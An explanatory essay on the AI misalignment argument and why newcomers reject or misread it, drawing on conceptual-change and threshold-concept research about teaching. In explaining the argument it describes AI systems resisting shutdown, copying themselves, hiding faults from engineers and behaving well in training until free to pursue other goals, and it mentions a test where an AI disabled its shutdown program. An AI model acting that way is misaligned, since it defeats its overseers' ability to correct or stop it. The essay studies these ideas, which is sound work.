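# Why newcomers reject or misread AI risk arguments, and the order in which the ideas are taught

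## The misalignment argument and the ways of not accepting it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. In a familiar, mild case, a video service may train a recommender to lengthen viewing time, as a stand-in for satisfaction, and end up with one that serves whatever people cannot stop watching. The misalignment argument begins with how developers train AI and ends with the claim that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about one part of it, machines that improve their own intelligence, in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the dangers at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument reached a wide public in 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely.

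Many people who encounter the misalignment argument reject it. Some have found a weak point, while others have misread it, meaning they think it claims something it does not. A newcomer is anyone encountering the argument for the first time, including an AI researcher who has never studied it. What newcomers think the argument claims affects a teacher's choice of which ideas to put first, which analogies to use and whether to open with catastrophe.

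### The argument in five steps

Writers cut the argument up differently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses three large claims ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), while AI Impacts, the research project that published her essay, also has a version four lines long. Five steps make it easier to see where an objection lands:

1. Developers train AI systems and do not write goals into them directly, so a system may end up with goals that nobody intended.
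2. Making a system more capable does not settle what its goals are.
3. Many different goals give a system reason to stay switched on and to gain resources.
4. A capable enough system could act on those reasons, against people's wishes.
5. Attempts to correct the system or switch it off could then fail.

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but developers make modern AI, as AI Impacts describes it, by repeatedly modifying a random system in the direction of the behaviour they want. They can check the behaviour but cannot reliably identify the goal behind it, and more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour throughout training. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that an older problem would remain even if developers could type goals in, because people are bad at saying exactly what they want. When King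 Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, his food turned to gold too.

Step 2, called orthogonality, is the claim that a system's capability does not determine its goals. A locksmith who can open any door in town can let people back into their homes or burgle them, and ten more years of practice would not determine which. Orthogonality implies only that cleverness alone is no safeguard, not that clever systems tend to be malicious.

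Step 3 is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a system reason to seek the same means. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail to Iceland both have reason to get money and stay alive. Swoboda and colleagues, following Bostrom, list four such means: self-preservation, resources, better cognitive abilities, and preserving current goals. A system doesn't need to fear death to have a reason to preserve itself, because it can't finish any task once it stops running.

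Step 3 assumes that the system pursues goals, and does so fairly doggedly, which Grace sets out as a separate claim. She describes a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end. At the other end is a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. Instrumental convergence matters a great deal for that system but hardly at all for the thermostat. Where future AI systems will fall on the spectrum is an open question, and it accounts for much of the disagreement among informed people.

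For step 4, Swoboda and colleagues describe an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly uses its improved abilities to improve itself further and quickly surpasses human intelligence. The argument doesn't require this. Grace's outline also allows a slow route, in which AI systems gradually gain money and influence because they are better at gaining them than people are. Step 5 then follows from steps 3 and 4, since a system that has both a reason to avoid shutdown or retraining and the ability to avoid it may well do so.

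The conclusion is that a catastrophe *could* happen, and how likely it seems depends on a person's confidence in each step. Someone who gives every step an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. At 50% a step, the result is about 3%. (Neither figure covers all AI risk, since there are other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to make weapons.) Two people who understand the argument equally well and differ only moderately over each step can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

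### Four people who have heard it

Understanding the steps is one thing and believing the conclusion is another, so there are four combinations. The speakers are invented.

Colin, who repairs lifts, says of AI, "It's a machine. It can't get angry and it can't want power, so why would it turn on anyone?" He has rejected an argument in which AI needs feelings, but feelings don't appear in any of the five steps. A real reader made much the same objection in a comment under Grace's essay, saying that software is not alive and so cannot become angry or greedy. The reader also said that people would remain free to ignore a computer's bad advice, which is a fair challenge to step 4 rather than a misreading. Colin probably believed that wanting requires feeling before he heard the argument. Psychologists of learning use the term "misconception" for a stable prior belief that conflicts with the idea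 being taught.

Ingrid, an economist, can explain the five steps of the argument without notes. She agrees that training gives imprecise results. "But conquering the world is a hugely inefficient way to do almost any job," she says, "and I don't see why that changes for a machine." She deserves an answer to that objection, and explaining the argument to her again would waste her time.

Tomás is certain that AI will wipe out humanity. "One day they'll wake up, see how we've treated them, and that'll be that," he says. He would give the same survey answer as a specialist who has spent years on the problem, but he expects AI to become conscious and take revenge. Proof that AI systems feel nothing would reassure him, even though it wouldn't refute any of the five steps in the misalignment argument.

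Priya, a doctor, thinks each step of the argument is more likely than not, "which still leaves me a long way from certain". She understands the argument and accepts it as grounds for taking the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but she would worry much less if someone showed her a dependable way to check what goals a trained system has.

These four people differ in their reasons and in what would change their minds, which a yes-or-no answer would not show.

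### Objections that engage with the steps

Ingrid's kind of rejection also appears in published work. Grace grants that training is imperfect but questions how much that matters. She argues that people's values differ too, so "human values" covers a range, and an AI whose goals fell within that range would be no worse a ruler than some human being. She thinks trained systems may well fall within it. In earlier warnings about AI, someone writes down a list of human values, forgets one item, such as the dislike of boredom, and gets a hideous future as a result. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. Image generators that learn from photographs of faces almost never do that. She suggests that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

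This is an objection to step 1, specifically to the move from "not exactly the intended goals" to "dangerous goals", and it succeeds on that point, because imperfect training alone is not enough to produce a catastrophe. Grace herself gives the best reply, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and behaves as if it had the intended goals until it is free to follow others. Its good behaviour in training would then not show how far its real goals are from the intended ones. A commenter on the essay adds that values are much harder to test for than faces, since anyone can see a missing nose.

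The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a doubt relevant to step 2 in a 2024 interview, which Swoboda and colleagues quote. She said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, for example that killing everyone is wrong. The standard answer is orthogonality. A system can know what people value without valuing it, just as a good con artist can know his victims' wishes very well without caring about them. Mitchell's doubt is stronger if the caring is supposed to come from training on human examples rather than from intelligence itself, in which case it becomes Grace's objection about faces.

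Grace objects to step 3, as Ingrid did, on the grounds that taking control takes effort. Controlling everything would help with nearly any goal if it took no effort. Grace wants some good romance in her life, and taking over the universe would technically help, but nobody in her position would consider it. She also imagines a superhuman system with the goal of raising Amazon's market share. It sells people more than is good for them, but killing them never looks like the best strategy. One reply is that takeover might be far easier for an advanced AI than for a person. Grace agrees that it would probably be easier, but asks whether it would be so *much* easier that a laughable plan becomes the obvious one. The basic argument doesn't settle this. Her objection is weaker against the other half of step 3, because avoiding shutdown can take much less effort than conquering the world, and a system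 with quite modest goals might still have reason to do it.

How hard takeover would be depends on step 4, which Grace also doubts. She argues that human power comes mostly from knowledge that many people accumulate and share, and only a little from any individual brain. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist renowned for his intelligence. So we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. But her best guess weakens this objection, because she thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with one another. The total amount of AI ability also matters. AI systems with the combined ability of one von Neumann probably could not take over, while systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could.

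Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an objection from newspapers and popular books that they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy anyone, people would have to build it, supply it with power and chips, automate the economy around it, give it access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off. They could intervene at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's short version was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use. The objection mainly targets step 5, the failure of correction, along with the access to the world that step 4 requires.

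Their reply treats the checkpoints before and after the arrival of superintelligence separately. Afterwards, they argue, a system that exceeds people in nearly every field, persuasion and hacking included, could copy itself to other machines, break into what nobody had given it, and prepare for the attempt to shut it down. That is persuasive only to someone who already grants step 4 in full, since it takes for granted the overwhelming superiority that Grace questions. Their case about the earlier checkpoint needs no such premise. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, although new abilities have often surprised the developers, and then competitors would have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in 2023 for a six-month pause, not one laboratory joined. (One of the paper's authors works at that institute.)

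Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but says she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Comprehension, probability, concern, priority and action

One of the best-known criticisms is compatible with all five steps of the argument. Its proponents claim that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues, who call this the Distraction Argument, find little evidence of such a diversion, and note that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed one about catastrophic risk. The criticism concerns what deserves attention, so a person could accept it and still think extinction likely.

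Studies of opinion on AI risk measure at least five different things, and headlines often swap one for another:

- Comprehension is whether a person can state what the argument claims.
- Probability is how likely the person thinks the outcome is.
- Concern is how much it worries them.
- Priority is where they rank it among other problems.
- Action is what they do about it, for instance with a vote, a donation or a change of career.

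Most US voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top issues, according to a 2026 poll. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), an article in the American magazine The Argument, reports the poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so by subtraction only about 2% did both. This means that more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not rank AI in their top two. Roughly two thirds of those who did rank it there did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other concerns, such as jobs.

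"Don't care" is a harsh summary of that. A top-two question leaves voters only one more choice once they have named the cost of living, and some respondents may think extinction is centuries away or that they can't affect it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and a colleague offered another explanation: the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. A looser question gives a much larger figure. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, and 85% named the economy.

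Answers about probability vary in the same way. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, nearly double the 27% in The Argument's poll. The polls used different wording and surveyed different groups, so the gap isn't evidence that people changed their minds.

Even more people are concerned, with Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finding that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This does not contradict the 27%, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty still has good reason to be very concerned. Concern can also change while the argument stays the same. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*,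 the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The five steps are the same for both groups, so they can hardly account for the difference on their own.

None of these polls tested comprehension, and Tomás and Priya would look alike in most of them. The polls didn't measure action either, though some asked about support for a policy, which is the closest they came. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Respondents could say this without having to act on it, and their reason need not have been misalignment. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The majority for safety standards must therefore include many who worry more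 about people misusing AI, and who may never have heard the misalignment argument.

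## Theories of why some ideas are hard to learn

Nadia, an invented hotel manager, hears the misalignment argument for the first time and says, "We can just turn it off." She may accept that a system might have a reason to avoid shutdown but expect people to notice in time, which is a serious objection to step 5. Or she may think an AI system has no more reason to stay on than a dishwasher has, in which case she has missed step 3, instrumental convergence. A teacher can find out which she means by asking, "Would it have any reason to stop you?" Nadia answers, "Of course not, it's a machine," which suggests she has missed step 3.

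Nadia has heard a clear explanation and kept the idea she came in with. Science teachers know this problem well, and researchers have studied it since the 1970s under the name "conceptual change", which means learning that requires people to revise ideas they already hold, not just add facts. Researchers disagree about why people like Nadia keep their original ideas, and so about what would help.

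### Four conditions for giving up an idea

Much of the later work builds on or argues with an account that four researchers at Cornell University published in 1982. Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, borrowed from philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn, who had described how scientists abandon one central idea for another. Most of the time, they argued, learners fit new information into the ideas they have. Occasionally those ideas can't cope, and learners have to reorganise or replace them. Four conditions usually have to hold before anyone does that:

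1. Dissatisfaction: the old idea has run into problems that it seems unable to solve.
2. Intelligibility: the learner can picture how the world would work if the new idea were true.
3. Plausibility: the new idea looks able to solve those problems, and it fits what else the learner knows.
4. Fruitfulness: the new idea explains further things or opens up new questions.

Plausibility here means how well an idea fits with a person's other beliefs, so a true idea can seem implausible. Before the twentieth century, physicists were reluctant to accept the geologists' correct view that the Earth was very old. Their doubt was sensible, because they knew of nothing that could have kept the sun burning for so long.

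To study the conditions in practice, Posner and colleagues interviewed physics instructors and students who had finished a unit on Einstein's special relativity, and asked them to solve two problems aloud. One student, told about two clocks that should show different times, asked, "Time only goes at one rate, right?" She kept her belief by treating the result as a convention, like the choice of level from which to measure potential energy. A tutor on the course accepted that a moving rod looks shorter but felt that the rod itself had not changed. Both could talk about relativity, but they had fitted it into the view of space and time that it was supposed to replace.

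Nadia meets none of the four conditions. Off switches have always worked for her, so she isn't dissatisfied with her idea. She can't picture how something without feelings could have a reason to stay on. Even if she could, she would find it implausible, because no machine in her hotel has ever resisted being turned off. She would meet the last condition, fruitfulness, when she saw that the same reasoning explains why a system might copy itself or hide a fault from its engineers. If Posner and colleagues are right, warning her more urgently will achieve very little, but a case that her idea can't explain might make her reconsider it.

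But one observation that conflicts with a learner's beliefs is seldom enough to change them. Posner and colleagues list four ways learners avoid the change: they reject the observation, call it irrelevant, keep it separate from their other beliefs, or reinterpret it to fit. Suppose Nadia reads that an AI system in a laboratory test disabled the program meant to shut it down. She can say that the researchers rigged the test, that a laboratory is nothing like a hotel, that computer science has its own rules, or that the system had a bug. Any of these might be an evasion, but the first and last might also be correct, and she would need to know the details of the test to tell.

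The relativity interviews suggest another difficulty: students and teachers can mistake understanding the parts for understanding the whole. Each of Einstein's two starting principles is fairly easy to understand alone, but imagining a world in which both are true is hard. People can make the same mistake with the misalignment argument. Nadia could agree with each of its five steps without noticing that step 3 bears on her off switch.

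In 1982 Posner and colleagues treated learning as a rational activity, in which people weigh ideas against evidence. Two of them later revised the theory to include people's motivation and the knowledge they can't put into words. Even in 1982, the group expected people to change their minds gradually, with "much fumbling about, many false starts and mistakes".

### Ideas filed under the wrong category

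After a ball thrown straight up leaves the hand, gravity is the only force acting on it, ignoring air resistance. Many students instead describe two forces. They say the hand puts an upward force into the ball, and that this force gradually drains away until gravity takes over at the top of the throw.

The psychologist Michelene Chi argues that students make errors of this kind because they put force in the wrong basic category. They think of it as a kind of matter, something a ball can contain and use up, when it belongs to a special class of processes. Correcting them fact by fact doesn't help much, because they put each new fact in the same wrong category. Chi recommends teaching the unfamiliar category first, then letting students develop the revised concepts within it. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) summarises her explanation alongside competing ones.

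On this account, Nadia has put AI in the category of appliances. An appliance has no aims and stays where its owner puts it, so when she hears that AI is becoming more capable, she imagines a more powerful appliance. Her teacher might leave shutdown aside at first and talk about things that pursue a goal without feeling anything, such as a chess program that defends its king but has no fear of losing. Once Nadia is comfortable with that category, she can use it to make sense of the claim that a system could have a reason to stay switched on.

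Chi's advice is harder to apply to AI than to physics, because physics teachers know which category is right. Future AI systems could fall anywhere on Grace's spectrum, from the thermostat upwards. Nadia can learn what a determined goal-pursuer would be like without agreeing that anyone will build one.

### Mixtures of old and new

Stella Vosniadou, a psychologist who studies how children learn science, expects people who have been partly taught a subject to mix what they were taught with what they already believed. According to Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013), young children organise their experience into a fairly coherent explanation of the physical world, called a framework theory. When children absorb school science into this framework, they can form synthetic conceptions. Some children, for instance, think the Earth is shaped like a pancake, because their teacher told them it is round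 and the ground looks flat.

A week later, Nadia has watched a lecture and partly changed her mind. "I get it now," she says. "It would fight back because it'd be frightened of dying. So don't give it feelings, and then we can turn it off." She now accepts that a system might resist shutdown, but explains this with her old belief that only creatures with feelings resist anything. Instrumental convergence doesn't require fear, so her safeguard would not prevent the problem the argument describes.

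Nobody would have made this mistake before hearing the lecture. Vosniadou's distinctive prediction is that a little teaching can produce new errors as well as remove old ones. The new errors are also harder to spot, since Nadia's conclusion now sounds much more like the lecturer's. A teacher who asked only whether AI might resist shutdown would conclude that she had understood.

### A theory or a collection of fragments?

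Chi and Vosniadou both think that something larger, a category or a framework, holds a learner's ideas in place. Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people have hundreds or thousands of small, loosely organised intuitions, and that different situations call up different ones. One of diSessa's examples is the sense that more effort brings more result and more resistance brings less. This intuition is neither true nor false in general, and it makes the basic law of electric circuits easy to learn.

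DiSessa therefore sees more merit in the students' account of the thrown ball. The upward "force" they describe is close to what physicists call momentum, and their feeling that something balances at the top of the throw is a rough version of the conservation of energy. A teacher can keep both intuitions and refine them. Arguing the students out of their whole outlook would discard these useful intuitions, and it would also be hopeless because they have hundreds of others.

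Nadia also has an intuition she can build on. She believes that machines stop when the power stops, but she knows that an ambitious colleague will resist having a half-finished project taken away. That second intuition is close to instrumental convergence, but she has never applied it to a machine.

The two accounts predict different answers if someone asks Nadia about a faulty lift, a program that has copied itself onto computers in forty countries, and the ambitious colleague. If she holds a coherent theory of machines, she should treat the lift and the program alike, but if she holds fragments, her answer may change with the example. She might say of the program, "Well, you'd never find them all," without noticing that she has given up her original claim.

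Researchers have argued for decades over whether learners' existing ideas are coherent or fragmented, mostly with evidence from physics and biology. DiSessa and colleagues (2004) tried to settle the dispute by studying the same concept as their opponents, in children of the same ages and with methods as similar as possible. DiSessa's history, ten years later, reports that the evidence on coherence is still contested, although he believes it increasingly favours fragments. *Conceptual change in a microcosm* (diSessa, 2017) goes further, arguing that one closely analysed episode of learning contradicts his rivals' core commitments. However, diSessa is the leading advocate of the fragments view, and a single episode can't show how most people learn.

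Even Nadia's answers would be hard to interpret. Vosniadou too expects fragmented ideas when teaching has been partial, and most adults have already picked up something about AI from films or the news. Inconsistent answers could come from someone who never had a theory, or from someone whose theory was disrupted by what they had picked up.

The dispute may matter less to a teacher than it seems to. According to *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories*, the two views lead to radically different curriculum designs, but diSessa finds that in practice both camps recommend much the same things, such as class discussion and analogies. He reports that almost all the lessons researchers have based on theories of conceptual change are effective, and that none is unquestionably better than the rest. So the theories are more useful for suggesting what to ask Nadia than for choosing how to teach her.

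### Threshold concepts

A second line of research examines the subject itself to find which ideas hold students up. Meyer and Land (2003), in *Threshold Concepts and Troublesome Knowledge*, proposed that some ideas are like doorways, which students must pass through to make further progress and which change how they see the whole subject. Their example is a cook who wants to cool a cup of tea. If the cook pours two identical cups and adds milk to one at once and to the other a few minutes later, the second cup ends up cooler, because hotter tea loses heat faster. A cook who understands this will watch how a chef uses pans and heat, and not just the ingredients.

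Most important ideas are not thresholds in this sense. Meyer and Land count gravity as a threshold concept in physics, but the centre of gravity is merely a core concept, something students must understand that does not change how they see the subject. They list five features, with a good deal of hedging:

- A threshold concept is transformative. It shifts how the learner sees the subject, and sometimes how the learner sees himself or herself.
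- It is probably irreversible, since people are unlikely to forget it. Experts therefore find it hard to remember what the subject looked like before, which makes them worse at helping beginners.
- It is integrative, in that it brings out hidden connections between things.
- It is often, though not always, bounded, meaning that it has edges, which may mark off one discipline from another.
- It is potentially troublesome.

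Threshold concepts are linked to conceptual change by being "troublesome". Stokes (2007), in *Research in Science Education*, suggests that they may be deeply entwined with misconceptions that are hard to shift. Their irreversibility is more doubtful, because experiments have repeatedly found that old ideas survive alongside the new ones, as Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023) report in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*.

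Meyer and Land draw on the education researcher David Perkins to describe the kinds of trouble learners have. Ritual knowledge is a routine without much meaning, such as the rule "invert and multiply" for dividing fractions. Inert knowledge sits unused until someone asks for it, like what Nadia knows about ambitious colleagues. Conceptually difficult knowledge, such as the fact that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum, clashes with everyday impressions. Alien knowledge comes from a perspective that conflicts with the learner's own. For example, Nadia looks at an off switch as the machine's owner, but to follow the argument she has to consider what shutdown would mean for the machine's task.

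Meyer and Land add tacit knowledge, which people share without examining it. Students raised on Western music may hear an Indonesian gamelan orchestra as out of tune because they have never noticed that the tuning system they learned is one of several. Similarly, Nadia has probably never put into words her assumption that machines are indifferent to being switched off, so she doesn't think to question it. Language also causes trouble when specialists use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. "Goal", "want" and "seek" suggest feelings to most people, which may have misled Colin, the lift repairer who said that AI can't want power.

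These kinds overlap, and Meyer and Land admit that they often occur together. Knowing which kind is causing the difficulty still helps in choosing a remedy. If the trouble is the word "want", a different word might be enough, while a tacit belief has to be stated explicitly before anyone can discuss it.

### Stuck on the doorstep

Learners can spend a long time halfway between an old understanding and a new one, and they tend to swing back and forth between the two. Meyer and Land call this state liminality, from the Latin for threshold, and developed the idea further in *Threshold concepts and troublesome knowledge (2)* (2005). *Revisiting postliminal variation in threshold concepts* (Calduch and Rattray, 2021) quotes a linguistics student from an earlier study who "understood the concept for about let's say 10 seconds" and then lost it again.

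Some learners resort to mimicry, using the right words without understanding them. Posner and colleagues had earlier seen something similar in their interviews. One student repeated an explanation of the clock problem without hesitation but showed no sign of comparing it with her own earlier attempt. An instructor who read the same explanation remembered it less exactly because he was using it to sort out his own ideas.

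Nadia, in this state, might say that "any goal gives a system a reason to stay on" and then ask why the engineers don't simply leave out the survival instinct. Her first remark would earn full marks in a quiz, but her question shows she still thinks a system needs a separate instinct to stay on, when the argument is that almost any task gives it a reason to. To tell mimicry from understanding, a teacher has to ask her about a case she hasn't seen before. People who accept the argument can be mimics just as easily as people who reject it, and they may be harder to catch because few teachers closely question a student who agrees with them.

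*Changing Our Minds* (Timmermans, 2010) argues that learners stay stuck because they try, often unknowingly, to keep their balance by fitting new experience into their existing outlook. Giving up that outlook can feel like losing part of oneself. *Threshold Concepts and Transformational Learning* (Land, Meyer and Baillie, 2010) likewise mentions learners who remain "defended" and do not want to let go of their customary way of seeing things. This explanation seems stronger than necessary for Nadia, who has little attachment to her ideas about off switches. It might fit an AI researcher better, since accepting the argument could mean seeing years of work differently.

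### Too loose to test?

In *Demystifying threshold concepts*, the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom (2007) argues that the whole idea is badly constructed, and that its definition makes it impossible, even in principle, to identify threshold concepts by experiment. This is largely because the definition is hedged. Stopford (2020) sets out the objection in detail in *Threshold concepts and certainty*. If gravity had every feature on the definition's list and heat had only one, the definition would not settle whether heat is a threshold concept. Stopford also worries that researchers use the loose list to choose their concepts and then cite those concepts as evidence for the list.

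Rowbottom also objects that difficulty depends on the learner, so an idea can be a threshold for one person and not for another. This seems clearly true of instrumental convergence. A civil servant who has struggled to close a committee may find it obvious that things with a purpose tend to keep themselves going.

*The Emperor's New Concept* argues that threshold concept theory does little more than relabel ideas that teachers already called fundamental or difficult, and its subtitle calls the theory unfalsifiable. *Uncovering Challenges and Pitfalls in Identifying Threshold Concepts*, a less hostile review, found more practical articles than theoretical or critical ones, and agreed with an earlier reviewer, Barradell, that the field was still "in its infancy".

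Defenders reply that the critics have mistaken a flexible framework for a set of criteria. Calduch and Rattray report that Land and others consider the framework more useful when it is flexible, but still require a threshold concept to transform the learner. Land calls this feature non-negotiable in *Toil and trouble*. Rowbottom had objected that all learning changes a person somehow. Defenders answer that crossing a threshold changes how someone sees the discipline or even the world.

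This justifies the framework as a teaching aid, because lecturers may learn something useful by asking where their students get stuck and what changes once they understand, whether or not the list picks out a special class of ideas. But if the framework is flexible enough to fit almost any hard idea, we learn little from finding that a particular idea fits it.

To defend the stronger claim, Stopford suggests looking for places where a subject conflicts with certainties so basic that people in a given culture rarely think of them as beliefs. The difficulty would then come from this conflict rather than from a student's abilities. "Machines do what we built them for" might be such a certainty, although many people have been frustrated by machines that don't. Stopford concedes that this approach would rule out most of the standard examples, such as opportunity cost in economics.

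### Testing two ideas from the misalignment argument

Meyer and Land based their list on interviews with economics lecturers and conversations with teachers of other subjects, so applying it to orthogonality and instrumental convergence is an inference. Even with Rowbottom's warning in mind, applying the list can at least suggest where newcomers might get stuck.

Orthogonality, the separation of capability from goals, would transform the view of someone who assumes that a brilliant machine must also be wise, but anyone who has read about a clever fraudster already half believes it. Economics teachers see the same variation with opportunity cost, which Calduch and Rattray describe as a comfortable formalisation for some students and counter-intuitive for others. Instrumental convergence is more plausibly transformative. It would lead Nadia to see the off switch as something the machine might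 have a reason to interfere with, rather than as a property of the machine.

Instrumental convergence is also more integrative than orthogonality. One piece of reasoning connects all four means on Bostrom's list, which would otherwise look like separate worries. Orthogonality mainly separates two things that people had conflated, which is useful but close to the opposite of integration.

"Bounded" is hard to apply to either orthogonality or instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is close to an old philosophical question, whether anyone can fully understand that an act is wrong and still not care. Instrumental convergence might separate people who study goal-pursuing systems from engineers who think of software as a tool, but almost any specialised idea separates people in this way, so this is weak evidence that the idea is bounded. Experiments would be needed to test whether either idea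 is irreversible, and people who seem to accept orthogonality may well say days later that a truly intelligent system would know better.

It is easy to agree with orthogonality and then never apply it. Instrumental convergence sounds alien from the start, and the everyday meaning of "want" makes it seem stranger. On balance, instrumental convergence fits Meyer and Land's description of a threshold concept reasonably well, while orthogonality looks more like a core concept, at least for people who don't already equate intelligence with goodness. If either idea could be causing a newcomer's trouble, it makes sense to check instrumental convergence first.

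### When experts dispute the lesson

Nearly all this research concerns subjects in which the teacher has the right answer. *Theorizing Concept Learning in Physics Education Research* (Amin, Levin and Levrini, 2023) describes the field as studying how learners reach an understanding "consistent with the accepted knowledge in some domain". A physics teacher can treat a student's continued belief in absolute time as unfinished learning. The misalignment argument is not accepted knowledge in this sense, since informed people such as Grace understand it and doubt several of its steps.

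The word "misconception" therefore needs care. Nadia's belief that machines have no reason to resist shutdown conflicts with instrumental convergence and leads her to misread the argument. But her belief could still be true of the AI systems that companies build, if most of them end up near the thermostat end of the spectrum. A teacher can correct her about what the argument claims with much more confidence than about what future machines will do.

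Even for relativity, Posner and colleagues asked whether teachers could realistically expect students to adopt the theory or should settle for helping them make sense of it. They noted that students without the standards to judge the theory could accept it only on some non-rational basis, such as the word of the book or the instructor. A newcomer who accepts the misalignment argument because Geoffrey Hinton does is in much the same position. The teacher's job with a disputed argument is therefore to make it intelligible and to explain fairly why some people find it plausible and others don't.

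The theory of threshold concepts can be misused to treat acceptance of an idea as the test of whether someone has understood it. Anyone who rejects the idea is then assumed not to have grasped it yet, and may be suspected of defending themselves against an uncomfortable truth. Ingrid, the economist who understood the argument and still objected to it, would be mistaken for someone who had not finished learning. Meyer and Land recognized this risk. They noted that threshold concepts are easier to identify in fields that agree on what they know, such as physics and medicine, and they asked whose threshold concepts a curriculum contains.

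If the lesson goes well, Nadia will be able to explain why a system with no feelings might have a reason to avoid being switched off, and to apply that reasoning to a case she hasn't heard before. She may then object that we'd catch the problem in time. Her teacher can argue with her about that without having to explain step 3 again.

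## Experiments on misconceptions in science teaching

Even if Nadia's lesson goes well, her old idea about machines might not be gone. Psychologists have tested for this in science subjects, where they can mark answers right or wrong, and have found signs of old ideas in people who learned better ones decades earlier.

### Timing true-or-false answers

Asking adults whether the sun goes round the Earth won't reveal whether any of that childhood belief remains, because they know it's false. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, instead timed 65 undergraduates as they judged 200 short statements true or false, on ten subjects from fractions to evolution. They asked the students to answer as quickly as they could without losing accuracy.

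Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", which is true according to both. They conflict on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth", which seems true to a child but is false. Shtulman and Valcarcel gave both kinds similar wording and length so that the conflicting statements would not take longer to read. If learning had erased the old ideas, both kinds should have been equally easy to judge.

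Averaged over the ten subjects, students got 84% of the agreeing statements right and 63% of the clashing ones. They took about 3.3 seconds over an agreeing statement and 3.8 over a clashing one. They were slower on clashing statements in every subject, although in two of the ten the difference was small enough to be chance. Shtulman and Valcarcel published a fuller study in 2012 with 150 students. According to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, those students took almost half a second longer on clashing statements, on average.

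Some of these results are better evidence than others. The 65 students in the earlier study scored 47% and 50% on clashing statements about evolution and mechanics, no better than guessing. Many of them had probably never learned the science, so their answers can't show what happens to an old idea after someone learns it. The results on fractions are stronger evidence, because students got 74% of the clashing statements right and still took 0.6 seconds longer over them. A few statements also have debatable answers. The answer key counted "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame is largely hot gas, and a student who knew that had a good reason to hesitate.

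### Physicists in a brain scanner

Undergraduates may have only a partial grasp of their science, so Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, scanned 25 people with physics doctorates. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of which parts of the brain are working harder. The physicists judged 128 statements, half about physics and half about biology, at about the level of a twelve-year-old's schoolwork.

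The physicists had spent years on their subject, yet they got 96.3% of the physics statements right when intuition and science agreed and only 80.6% when they clashed. They took an average of 3,542 milliseconds on the first kind of statement and 4,181 on the second, which is 18% longer.

Clashing physics statements also produced more activity in several frontal brain areas, including the left inferior frontal gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus on both sides. Other experiments have linked these areas to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response that comes easily. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues inferred that even experts probably have to suppress the naive idea to give the scientific answer.

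### From a delay to a suppressed idea

That inference treats a delay as evidence of a conflict between two ideas, and frontal activity as evidence that one of them is being suppressed. The second step is weaker because the same frontal areas also help people keep information in mind and switch between tasks. Psychologists call inferring a mental process from brain activity "reverse inference". Allaire-Duquette and colleagues name it as a main limitation of their study and advise treating the findings with considerable caution.

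There are further reasons for caution. The study had only 25 participants and no comparison group of non-physicists. The team located the extra activity for physics with a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the very large number of points in the brain they were comparing, so some of it could be chance. They had also predicted more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area associated with detecting conflict, but found it only for the biology statements, not for those in the physicists' own field. This may be because, as they suggest, the physicists felt surer of their physics.

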